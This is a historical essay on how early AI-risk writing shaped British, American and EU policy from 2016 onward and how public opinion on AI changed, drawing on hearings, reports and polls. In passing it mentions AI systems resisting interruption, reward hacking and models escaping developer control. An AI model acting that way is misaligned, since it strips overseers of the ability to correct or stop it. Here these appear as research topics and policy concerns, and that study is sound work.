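In late 2023 Grace and others repeated the survey with 2,778 authors from leading AI conferences and journals. The date for even odds of machines doing every task was now 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey only a year before. For machines that could do every occupation, the date was 2116, so the old gap between tasks and occupations had shrunk only to 69 years. The median chance of an outcome as bad as extinction was still 5 per cent.

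## What governments took up, 2016 to 2018

Most of the AI researchers surveyed in 2016 thought the danger was real but not urgent, and governments came to a similar view. Officials and legislators had heard of the warnings by Musk and Hawking, and some took evidence from Bostrom or his colleagues. The officials and legislators then mostly made recommendations about liability, bias, skills and security.

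### The House of Commons inquiry

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee began its inquiry in March 2016 because the British government could not produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy when the committee asked for one. The committee received 67 written submissions and questioned 12 witnesses. One witness, Owen Cotton-Barratt, worked at Bostrom's institute, which also submitted written evidence jointly with the Cambridge centre, the Future of Life Institute and another Oxford group.

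The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), the transcript of the first hearing, shows that the press warnings had reached MPs. The chair, Nicola Blackwood, opened with Musk's remark about "summoning the demon". Nick Jennings, who spoke for a Royal Society working group, answered that general AI was "an extremely long way away". By the end of the first session the MPs were discussing *The Terminator*, *Star Trek* and Asimov's laws, and Blackwood asked to draw everyone back "from the apocalyptic abyss". She then asked the second panel about Hawking's views.

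Cotton-Barratt told her that experts on average put even odds on human-level AI between 2040 and 2050, with perhaps a 10 per cent chance in the 2020s. He acknowledged that people who choose to work on AI may be optimists. Asked what legislators should do now, he said that it was too early to answer the long-term questions definitively and that they should not try. He made the sensible but undemanding suggestion that they instead check whether rules made for present systems would still work if the systems became radically more capable.

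The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's report *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) quotes the 2014 article by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek in its introduction, as evidence of a debate about general AI. Its pages on safety and control deal with the more immediate problem of how to test software that keeps learning after release. In those pages, the committee mentions *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and work by DeepMind and Oxford on a "kill switch", code that would let people interrupt a system without the system learning to avoid interruption.

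The MPs thought it too soon for regulations covering the whole field. They recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, based at the Alan Turing Institute, to establish principles and advise the government on any regulation needed. In the press notice, Wired-Gov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016), the interim chair, Tania Mathias, said that AI had some way to go before it resembled *Star Wars*. The government published its response in January 2017, according to the UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*. It did not create the commission. The nearest equivalent was the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which ministers announced that November.

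Galanos's thesis about famous outsiders fits the hearing better than the report. The chair drew questions from Musk and Hawking, but specialists answered them, and the committee mostly followed their answers.

### The White House report

On 12 October 2016, the day the Commons report came out, the Obama administration published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council's report followed five public workshops and a request for comments that drew 161 responses.

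MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces parts of the responses. Bostrom proposed four "shovel ready" research topics, including scalable oversight, reward hacking and how to stop an algorithm from resisting interruption. The AAAI, the profession's main society, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom had described it. But it also wanted the government to fund a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering", which overlapped with the research he proposed. The US Chamber of Commerce, by contrast, said that fears of rogue AI rest on the idea that machines can become sentient, and the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, said doomsday scenarios belonged in novels and "high-school debate clubs".

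The White House officials fairly described the intelligence explosion and the possibility of extinction in two paragraphs, then concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". They reasoned that in the near to medium term the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether or not the fears were justified. They thought the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to work on present problems of security, privacy and safety, while investing in research on longer-term capabilities.

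This is a better argument than calling the danger remote, but it still holds only if the danger is remote. Altman had proposed in 2015 that a regulator inspect any group close to building a superhuman machine, which nobody would want merely to protect privacy. If such a machine was decades away, though, the regulator would have had nothing to inspect. In the covering letter, Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, and chief technology officer, Megan Smith, called machines with broad human-level intelligence "very unlikely" within 20 years. Half of that period has now passed, and their prediction looks much less likely to hold.

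The officials hedged it even then. They cited Müller and Bostrom's survey, with its median date of 2040, though they described its mixed group of respondents simply as AI researchers. They also recommended that a government subcommittee watch for milestones on the way to general AI and report to senior officials. The government was to watch for the same milestones in other countries, and companies were to warn it when one was near. The officials noted that monitoring would get harder if competition made companies more secretive.

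Researchers had suggested three kinds of milestone to them:

- A single system succeeds at broader and less structured tasks, such as all the routine work of cleaning a house.
- One method replaces several that had each suited a different type of problem.
- A system transfers what it has learned, for instance from translating English into Spanish to writing poetry in Russian.

Language models have since largely done the second and third, and the first for computer work but not for housework. But the administration that asked for the monitoring left office three months after the report.

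*Concrete Problems* had more visible success. Its first author, Dario Amodei, spoke at the workshop on safety and control, and several other speakers referred to the paper. The White House report, published less than four months after the paper, reprints its list of the cleaning robot's possible mistakes almost in full. One of the report's 23 recommendations was that AI and safety professionals work towards a mature field of AI safety engineering, much as the AAAI had suggested. This is good evidence that the accident framing reached officials, though none of the recommendations came with money for that work.

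Obama discussed the subject himself in *Wired*, which he guest-edited that autumn. Nextgov's *Obama Discusses His Artificial Intelligence Fears* (2016) quotes him telling his national security team, "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world". He told them to worry instead about hostile governments or groups breaking into computer systems. In the passage MIRI quotes, he says he has spoken to Musk and sees "some prudence" in looking for benchmarks that would show general intelligence coming. He thought that if people could see it coming over three or five decades, their children or grandchildren would work out what to do.

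MIRI called the White House report "very promising", which suggests it had expected little. Bill Hibbard, who had published a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, was more critical. His *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* argued that the public should have democratic control over AI's development, but that officials underestimated AI and so made recommendations on transparency that were too weak.

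### Two versions of a European resolution

The strongest official warning of these years appeared in a draft and was left out of the final text. Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg member of the European Parliament, presented the draft, the Parliament's *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), in May 2016. The final text, the Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), followed in February 2017, after six other committees had given their opinions and the Parliament's science and technology panel had commissioned a study.

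| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Adopted text, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| AI surpassing human intellect | Possible within a few decades, and a possible threat to human control and "the survival of the species" | Possible in the long term, with no consequence given |
| Economic promise | "Virtually unbounded prosperity" in the longer term | Efficiency, savings and better services |
| Asimov's laws | Directed at designers until robots become self-aware, if they ever do | Directed at designers |
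| Research on risks | Programmes with a short-term check on their results | Research into "possible long-term risks and opportunities" |
| Human control | Not among the general principles | People must have control over intelligent machines "at all times" |

The speculation about both utopia and extinction was removed. But as the last two rows show, the members of the Parliament added two demands that a prediction of danger would support, even though they had dropped the prediction itself. The demand for control at all times may have had more to do with care robots and driverless cars than with superintelligence, and the resolution gives no method for achieving it.

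The Parliament cannot propose EU laws itself, so most of the resolution consists of requests to the European Commission. The Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on liability and to consider creating a register of advanced robots and a European agency for robotics and AI. The Commission could refuse these requests but had to give its reasons. The resolution passed by a large majority, though published counts differ. EU Reporter (2017) gives 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, while the Parliament's own summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions.

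The press mostly wrote about other things. CNN (2016) quoted the line about the survival of the species in a story about taxing robots. When the legal affairs committee approved its report the following January, the International Business Times recalled Bostrom's call for rules to control machines and wrote that European lawmakers, "it seems, are listening", but gave no evidence for this. The recitals of the two texts mention Mary Shelley, Karel Čapek and Asimov, but not Bostrom.

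Most headlines were about a suggestion that the Commission consider a legal status for robots as "electronic persons". Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU’s draft report on robotics* (2017) called this focus regrettable and the proposed code of conduct for robot designers more important. In 2018, 162 experts signed an open letter against legal status for robots. According to Agence Europe's *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*, Delvaux replied that the Parliament had only asked for an analysis of the question.

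### The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence

In February 2018, 26 researchers published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report written with policymakers in mind. It came out of a 2017 workshop. Miles Brundage, who had reviewed *Superintelligence* in 2015 and now worked at Bostrom's institute, led it with Shahar Avin of the Cambridge centre. The other authors included Amodei, Jack Clark of OpenAI, and specialists in cybersecurity and weapons.

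They considered only techniques that existed or were plausible within five years, and only harm that somebody intends. AI, they argued, would make existing attacks cheaper and so more common, make new ones possible, and make attacks in general more precise and harder to trace. They sorted the threats into three domains:

- Digital security: software could write a convincing personal email to each of thousands of victims, a fraud that had previously taken a person's time for every target.
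- Physical security: people could use drones or other robots as weapons, or cause driverless cars to crash.
- Political security: governments could analyse mass surveillance automatically, and propagandists could fake video or tailor their messages to each voter.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes an imaginary attack in which a cleaning robot joins identical machines at a finance ministry, cleans alongside them, and explodes when it recognises the minister's face. Dario Amodei, who worked on the report, had also helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which used the example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase. The robot in the later example does exactly what its owner intended, so better reward design would not have prevented the attack.

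Brundage and his co-authors made four main recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. Researchers should take seriously that their work can be used for good or harm, and warn the people concerned when they foresee a harmful use. The field should borrow good practice from areas with more experience of this problem, especially computer security. Finally, a wider range of people should join the discussion. They also wanted researchers to examine whether to publish everything, for example by assessing a technique's risks before releasing it. OpenAI tried a version of this a year later, when it withheld the full GPT-2 language model for nine months out of concern about misuse.

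Officials found this framing more usable because police forces, armies and cybersecurity agencies already existed to deal with hostile people, so a minister who accepted the argument knew which agencies to involve. A five-year horizon also suited governments better than a fifty-year one, and nobody had to decide whether a machine could have goals. Governments also had to accept little that was new. Obama had drawn the same line in 2016, before the report existed, and even the Chamber of Commerce, in the submission that dismissed rogue AI, agreed that people might "wield AI harmfully" and that this needed scrutiny.

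"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" deliberately excluded accidents and the danger that competitors with no bad intentions would cut corners on safety. Measures against misuse often keep a technology in trusted hands, which helps little if the trusted people cannot control it. A government that sees AI mainly as a rival's weapon also has a reason to build its own faster.

### The House of Lords and the American commission

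Two months later a House of Lords committee published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, after receiving more than 200 written submissions. Bostrom had given evidence in person in October 2017, but the committee concentrated on the AI that people were using or soon would be, and made recommendations on data, skills, bias and the health service. It came closest to addressing loss of control in the last of five principles for a proposed code, that nobody should ever give AI the autonomous power "to hurt, destroy or deceive" people. This principle covers some of what Bostrom feared, but it concerns power that people decide to grant, whereas in his account a machine acquires it.

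The US Congress treated AI mainly as a matter of competition with other countries. Representative Elise Stefanik introduced a bill for a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in March 2018, and Congress included a version of it in that August's defence act. This was the first national AI commission that Congress created, and its job was to study how the United States could keep its lead, what other countries were doing, and the risks of using AI in war, including escalation. It was not the regulator Musk had wanted, which could have made companies pause, and the law does not mention superintelligence. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, became chairman, and one of the members was Eric Horvitz, who had convened the sceptical AAAI panel ten years before. In its final report in 2021, the commission warned that America was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the age of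 AI.

### Oxford's claims of influence

The University of Oxford said in its submission to the 2021 research assessment that Bostrom and his colleagues had "informed policy decisions about AI", citing paragraphs of three parliamentary reports.

The best supported claim is that Cotton-Barratt's testimony informed the Commons committee's recommendation of a standing commission. The cited paragraphs quote him and report that his institute and its partners had proposed a "Warnock-Style" commission, named after the 1980s inquiry into the ethics of IVF. They also report that Nesta, a British innovation charity, had made the case for a Machine Intelligence Commission in a February 2016 paper, before the committee's inquiry opened. A footnote credits a third group with the Warnock comparison, and Jennings had praised the Warnock inquiry at the same hearing before Cotton-Barratt spoke. So Oxford's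 researchers were among several people who wanted such a body, and were not the first. The university also dates the testimony to 24 March, two months too early.

Oxford's other claims of influence are weaker. After hearing from Bostrom and his institute, the Lords recommended more funding for doctoral places in AI, and asked funders to insist that applicants show awareness of how their research might be misused. The funding would train more people to build AI, and many others wanted it for economic reasons. The request to funders does resemble the institute's work, though it concerns only misuse. The third report came from an all-party parliamentary group, which has no official standing. It quoted Allan Dafoe's remark that AI is both a national and an international issue and recommended considering it as both, which few would dispute.

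The university's own summary of its policy influence lists a proposed commission, research funding, ethics in grant applications and attention to other countries. None of these is a measure against existential risk. But Bostrom's institute had become a body that Parliament consulted about AI, which few people would have predicted in 2009. Being consulted may have mattered more than any of the recommendations.

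### From the early texts to Bletchley and after

Five years later, governments held a summit centred on the subject that officials had set aside. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, said in October 2023 that in the most extreme and unlikely cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, and he used the word "superintelligence". The following week he hosted the summit at Bletchley Park, where Good and Turing had broken codes. Musk, Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and Stuart Russell attended. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes.

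The best-documented links are through individual people. In April 2024 the American institute appointed Paul Christiano as its head of AI safety. He had co-written *Concrete Problems* with support from one of the Future of Life Institute's first grants. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, had co-written papers with Bostrom's colleagues in Oxford. Bostrom's institute also closed in April 2024. Christiano and Leung might both have reached similar jobs by another route.

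Later government texts also use the vocabulary of this early writing. The Bletchley declaration combines the misuse framing with the control problem when it refers to risks from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The EU repeated that phrase almost word for word in the preamble to its AI Act of 2024. Ten years earlier, "alignment" in this sense was hardly known outside a few research groups. California's 2025 law on frontier AI counts a model's escape from its developer's control among the catastrophic risks that large companies must assess. The shared wording shows where the ideas came from, but not that they caused the laws.

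The early texts cannot have been the immediate cause of government action in 2023, because governments had already had them for years. Officials in 2016 knew the argument and summarised it accurately, but put it aside mainly because they believed general AI was decades off. ChatGPT and GPT-4 undermined that belief in a few months. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the danger, and the heads of the leading laboratories signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction with pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak's summit followed within six months. The earlier writing had supplied a detailed account of what might go wrong, as well as people who had worked on the problem for years and could take government jobs. Without that account and those people, ministers alarmed by ChatGPT would probably still have acted, but perhaps only on fraud, jobs and cyberattacks.

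Those concerns have regained some prominence. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to stress crime and national security, and that June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British institute continued its work on loss of control, and in July it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research.

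## What the public came to believe

Several researchers and pollsters measured how newspapers, Twitter users and ordinary people regarded AI during the years the early texts appeared. A few of them reused questions from earlier surveys, so readers can check their results for a change around 2014.

### Thirty years of the New York Times

The longest record is in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by Ethan Fast of Stanford and Eric Horvitz, who had convened the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009. They collected every *New York Times* article from January 1986 to May 2016, more than three million, and picked out the little over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Each paragraph went to three workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who were paid 15 cents a time to rate how closely it concerned AI and how optimistic it was,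 and to tick any specific hopes or fears it mentioned, such as better healthcare or people losing control of powerful systems.

Coverage of AI fell after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Over the whole period, optimistic articles were two to three times as common as pessimistic ones. But the share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control more than tripled compared with the 1980s, and worry about jobs also increased sharply.

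The rise in coverage began almost five years before *Superintelligence* came out, so the book cannot have started it. Fast and Horvitz were unsure of the cause, but noted that the rise followed the revival of neural networks and a front-page story about Horvitz's own panel. As an example of the growing fear, they quoted a 2009 article about computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Horvitz's panel had doubted that such a loss was likely. An article can therefore add to the count even when the people in it mostly reject the fear it reports.

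The workers also found only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year, so a few extra articles could change the yearly share a lot. To avoid missing rare items, Fast and Horvitz accepted a label if just one of the three workers had ticked it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about one label in five was wrong. At that rate, some 44 of the 231 mentions would be mistakes. Requiring two workers to agree removed the errors but missed 41 per cent of the genuine cases.

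Fast and Horvitz then trained a program on the newspaper labels and ran it on Reddit posts about AI from 2010 to 2015. They found a similar rise in talk of losing control, so the trend was not limited to one newspaper. The press warnings clearly contributed to this trend, since one of the examples is a 2015 article explaining why Musk and Hawking were worried. "Doomsday" was among the keywords most closely associated with AI in 2010–2015. This is good evidence that people who read the *Times* or used Reddit had become more familiar with the subject, but not that they had come to believe in the danger.

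### Lay and expert posts

Manikonda and Kambhampati (2018), in *Tweeting AI*, analysed over two million tweets about AI from more than 40,000 users. The tweets were more positive than is usual for Twitter, and lay users were more positive than experts. This is compatible with Neri and Cozman's finding that Twitter's image of AI risk was mostly of existential risk, because they studied how people talked about risk, which can be negative even when most tweets about AI are positive.

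Surveys from the same period suggest that Twitter was a poor guide to public opinion. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults for GovAI, a research group that was then part of Bostrom's institute, and published the results the following year. *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of their report, compares the public with the AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues had surveyed in 2016. Both groups' average expectations of very capable AI were close to neutral, but the public was more pessimistic, averaging −0.17 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 0.08 for the researchers.

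Manikonda and Kambhampati also found that women were more positive than men about AI's effects, whereas GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI* cites a 2017 European survey in which 67 per cent of men and 54 per cent of women viewed AI positively. The most likely explanation is that people who chose to tweet about AI tended to like it. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) later compared the views of 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic experts on 71 possible developments. The experts again expected less risk and more benefit than the public did.

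### The same questions in 1987, 2015 and 2023

The Monmouth University Poll, an American survey, provides the best comparison over time. It telephoned 1,005 adults between 30 March and 2 April 2015, two months after Gates's remarks on Reddit, and asked how worried they were that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. It also repeated a question about harm and good that the firm Cambridge Reports had asked in 1987. In January 2023, it asked 805 adults the same questions (Monmouth University Poll, 2023).

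| Answer | 1987 | April 2015 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI would do more good than harm | 20% | 11% | 9% |
| About equal amounts of each | 29% | 43% | 46% |
| More harm than good | 39% | 42% | 41% |
| Very or somewhat worried about human existence | – | 44% | 55% |
| Had heard a lot about recent AI developments | – | 12% | 35% |

In 1987, long before Bostrom wrote about AI risk, nearly four in ten Americans already expected AI to do more harm than good. That share has barely changed since. The share who were optimistic fell from 20 per cent in 1987 to 11 per cent in 2015, but there are no polls from the years between to show when it fell.

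In 2015, worry about human existence was about equally common among people who followed AI news and people who didn't: 44 per cent of those who had heard a lot about recent developments were worried, 42 per cent of those who had heard a little and 47 per cent of those who had heard nothing. If the press warnings had caused the worry, it should have been more common among those who followed the news. Education could be hiding some effect of the news, because graduates followed it more closely but were less worried (28 per cent, against 54 per cent of people with a high school education or less). But graduates were presumably also the most likely to have read Bostrom and Urban, so the worry was most common among the people least likely to have read those texts.

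The direct effect of *Superintelligence* would have been too small for a poll to detect. Even if all of its roughly 250,000 buyers had been American adults and the book had persuaded every one, they would have made up about 0.1 per cent of the adult population. If the early texts changed public opinion, they must have done so mainly through newspapers, television and conversation.

Existential worry rose from 44 to 55 per cent between the two polls. Monmouth gives margins of error of 3.1 points for the first poll and 5.7 for the second, or roughly 6.5 points for the difference, so the increase is probably real. But because the polls were eight years apart, the increase could have come soon after the first or in the two months before the second, when ChatGPT was new and six in ten Americans had already heard of products like it. In 2023, too, people who had heard a lot about AI were about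 as worried as people who had not.

### European attitudes to robots

European polls from these years were mostly about robots. In *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, Gnambs and Appel compared surveys from 2012, 2014 and 2017, with more than 80,000 face-to-face interviews in 27 countries. On a scale from 0 to 9, the average view of robots fell from 6.20 in March 2012 to 6.01 in December 2014 and 5.79 in March 2017.

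The details suggest that people were worried about jobs. Between 2014 and 2017, their comfort with having a robot assist them at work fell from 5.00 to 4.17, while their comfort with having a robot operate on them rose slightly, from 2.99 to 3.19. Someone who had come to fear superintelligence would have had little reason to single out the workplace. The interviewers also described a robot as something like a factory helper or a cleaner, so respondents were probably not thinking of the kind of AI Bostrom described.

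In the European Commission's 2017 survey, *Attitudes towards the impact of digitisation and automation on daily life*, 88 per cent of Europeans agreed that robots and AI "require careful management". When Zhang and Dafoe put a similar question to Americans a year later, 82 per cent agreed. Advocates of regulation can fairly cite these figures, but it is hard to tell from them which danger people had in mind, since someone worried about factory accidents could agree as readily as someone worried about extinction. Fewer than half of the Europeans surveyed had heard, read or seen anything about AI in the previous year.

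### What Americans expected in 2018

Zhang and Dafoe came closest to asking the public about Bostrom's subject. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as machines that can do almost every economically relevant task better than the median human. The median respondent gave this a 54 per cent chance of arriving by 2028 and 88 per cent by 2068. Using the same statistical method as the 2016 survey of researchers, Zhang and Dafoe calculated that the public saw a 50 per cent chance of it arriving by 2026, while the researchers had seen the same chance by 2061. The researchers' definition was stricter, but Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this explained such a large gap.

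They then asked how such machines would affect humanity in the long run. According to AI Impacts, 5 per cent chose "extremely good", 21 per cent "on balance good", 21 per cent neutral, 22 per cent "on balance bad" and 12 per cent "extremely bad", an option that mentioned possible human extinction. Another 18 per cent didn't know. AI researchers gave a similarly bad outcome an average probability of 9 per cent, but that can't be compared directly with the 12 per cent here, which is a share of respondents.

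Although one American in eight expected something that bad, AI ranked near the bottom when the survey asked about dangers in general. Zhang and Dafoe showed each person five of fifteen global risks and asked how likely and how harmful each would be over the next ten years. Americans rated harm from AI among the less likely and less serious risks, along with harm from synthetic biology, and well below cyberattacks and extreme weather. Zhang and Dafoe suggested that most people might not have regarded AI as a serious danger, or might have expected the harm to come more than ten years later.

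The probabilities people gave may be unreliable. Taken literally, their answers implied that about eight of the fifteen disasters would each seriously harm at least a tenth of humanity within a decade. Zhang and Dafoe suspected that people tended to choose the middle of the scale, and the 54 per cent forecast for machine intelligence may partly reflect the same habit. The wording of a question also affects the answers. In a Gallup poll published the same year, 77 per cent of Americans expected AI to have a mostly or very positive effect on how people live and work over the next ten years.

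Zhang and Dafoe also showed some respondents a message about AI's threat to humanity. According to GovAI's summary, it did not change their views on whether the United States should invest more in military AI or cooperate with China to avoid an arms race. A message about the risks of the arms race slightly reduced support for the investment. In Scott Alexander's earlier experiment, whole essays had raised his readers' concern about AI by half a point out of ten, but Zhang and Dafoe's result suggests that a short warning about humanity's survival doesn't readily change opinions on policy.

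Kate Crawford suggested in 2016 that affluent men feared superintelligence because they had so little else to fear from AI. The survey counts against that explanation for the wider public, because men and people with high incomes were more likely than women and people with low incomes to support developing high-level machine intelligence. Crawford was writing about the loudest voices, though, and may well have been right about them.

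### Films as a rival explanation

In 2015, 47 per cent of Americans who had heard nothing about recent AI developments were worried that AI might threaten human existence. They probably didn't get the idea from Bostrom, but many must have seen *The Terminator*. *Life, but not as we know it* (Goode, 2018) traces stories of rebellious machines from Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.* through *2001: A Space Odyssey* to *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. In each, a machine becomes conscious, turns on its makers and threatens to replace them. Cambridge Reports conducted its 1987 poll three years after the first *Terminator* film.

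Fiction had shaped what people meant by "AI". *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) discusses a British study in which a quarter of people associated AI mainly with robots. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, 64 per cent of those asked about AI thought that social robots used it, but most did not think Google Search or Google Translate did. Researchers interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* complained that the dominant stories about AI came from science fiction. One of them put Bostrom's and Tegmark's books in much the same category, praising their "wonderful stories" but doubting that the best stories described the greatest risk.

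Films explain the general level of worry better than the early texts do, since the worry is older than the texts and doesn't depend on following the news. They explain particular rises less convincingly. *Ex Machina*, for example, opened in American cinemas a week after Monmouth finished its 2015 interviews. *Transcendence* came out a year earlier, and Hawking and his co-authors used it to introduce their warning, so a film and a text could also reinforce each other.

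The *New York Times* study can't separate the two causes either. Fast and Horvitz gave "Skynet or 'Ex Machina' scenarios" as their examples of losing control, so their count included the fear as Hollywood presented it as well as Bostrom's version. They found that mentions of AI in fiction also grew over the period, although the link between AI and the keyword "science fiction" was strongest in the early 1990s.

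In most of the films Goode describes, the machine rebels against its makers, whereas in Bostrom's account it faithfully pursues a goal they failed to think through. *Ex Machina* is closer to Bostrom's account than most, because its robot, Ava, uses a sympathetic visitor to escape and then leaves him locked in, apparently indifferent to whether he lives. A pollster could ask worried people why an AI might harm them and count how many describe hatred and how many describe indifference. None of these polls did, so their results don't distinguish people who feared Skynet from people who had read *Superintelligence*.

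### Testing the distraction claim

In 2023 a *Nature* editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" repeated the complaint that warnings of extinction distract people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third another 4,800 Americans.

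Hoes and Gilardi had three groups of participants read five headlines with opening sentences. One group read about existential threats, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

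The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't lower ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised those ratings by 0.18 points. People in the third experiment thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

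One result favored the critics' claim. In the second experiment, participants who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the large number of comparisons, this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. The third and largest experiment showed no such effect, and its estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. The evidence therefore counts against the distraction claim among ordinary readers, but it covers only one brief exposure to a few headlines, and years of front-page coverage might have a different effect.

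The experiments also help explain why the warnings didn't produce a public movement. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which they wrote for people who want to mobilise the public. They concluded that extinction had failed as a rallying point and that people became more concerned when they read about jobs, relationships and mental health. They suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths and find exponential growth hard to picture.

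### After ChatGPT

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) gives the full series of results.

| Feeling about AI in daily life | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern outweighs excitement | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
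| Both about equal | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| Excitement outweighs concern | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

Nearly all the change came between Pew's survey of December 2022, carried out within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and its survey the following summer. A new product that millions of people were trying for themselves explains a jump of 14 points in eight months much better than Bostrom's book, which was nine years old by then. A study cited by Brauner and colleagues compared newspaper headlines from before and after ChatGPT's launch and found that coverage of AI had become more frequent and more negative. Stony Brook University's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* (2024) compared surveys from 2021 and 2023 and reported that Americans had gained confidence in what AI can do.

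But the same eight months included the open letter calling for a pause, Hinton's departure from Google and the statement comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. These warnings drew on arguments that the early writers had worked out, and reporters took them seriously because ChatGPT had just made AI look powerful. Pew's figures can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of the warnings. The early texts may have helped determine what some people feared once ChatGPT gave them a reason to think about AI.

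In 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned. The total of 46 per cent is nine points below Monmouth's figure from the same year, probably partly because YouGov asked whether AI "will cause the end of the human race", while Monmouth asked only whether it could eventually pose a threat. In a follow-up YouGov poll, more people were worried about each of at least four other possible causes of extinction than about AI.

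European opinion has been more favourable, at least about work. The European Commission's *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that more than 60 per cent view robots and AI at work positively. But the full report, Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), notes that positive views of the latest digital technologies had declined over seven years.

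American views of AI grew more negative again in 2026, and the new worries are mostly about everyday life. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) draws on a Pew survey of 5,273 adults that October. More people than before thought AI was moving too fast, and the share expecting it to harm the environment and schools over the next twenty years had risen sharply. The pollster AP-NORC also reported in October that most adults think AI is developing too fast. Pew's August report found growing worry about job losses.

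Young adults account for much of the recent change. In Monmouth's 2023 poll they were the age group least worried about AI's threat to human existence: 46 per cent were worried, compared with 61 per cent of people aged 55 and over. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reports that by June 2026 they were the group most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves. The questions differ, so young people have not necessarily become more afraid of extinction. Most of them were children when *Superintelligence* came out, and they are now looking for work while companies adopt AI.
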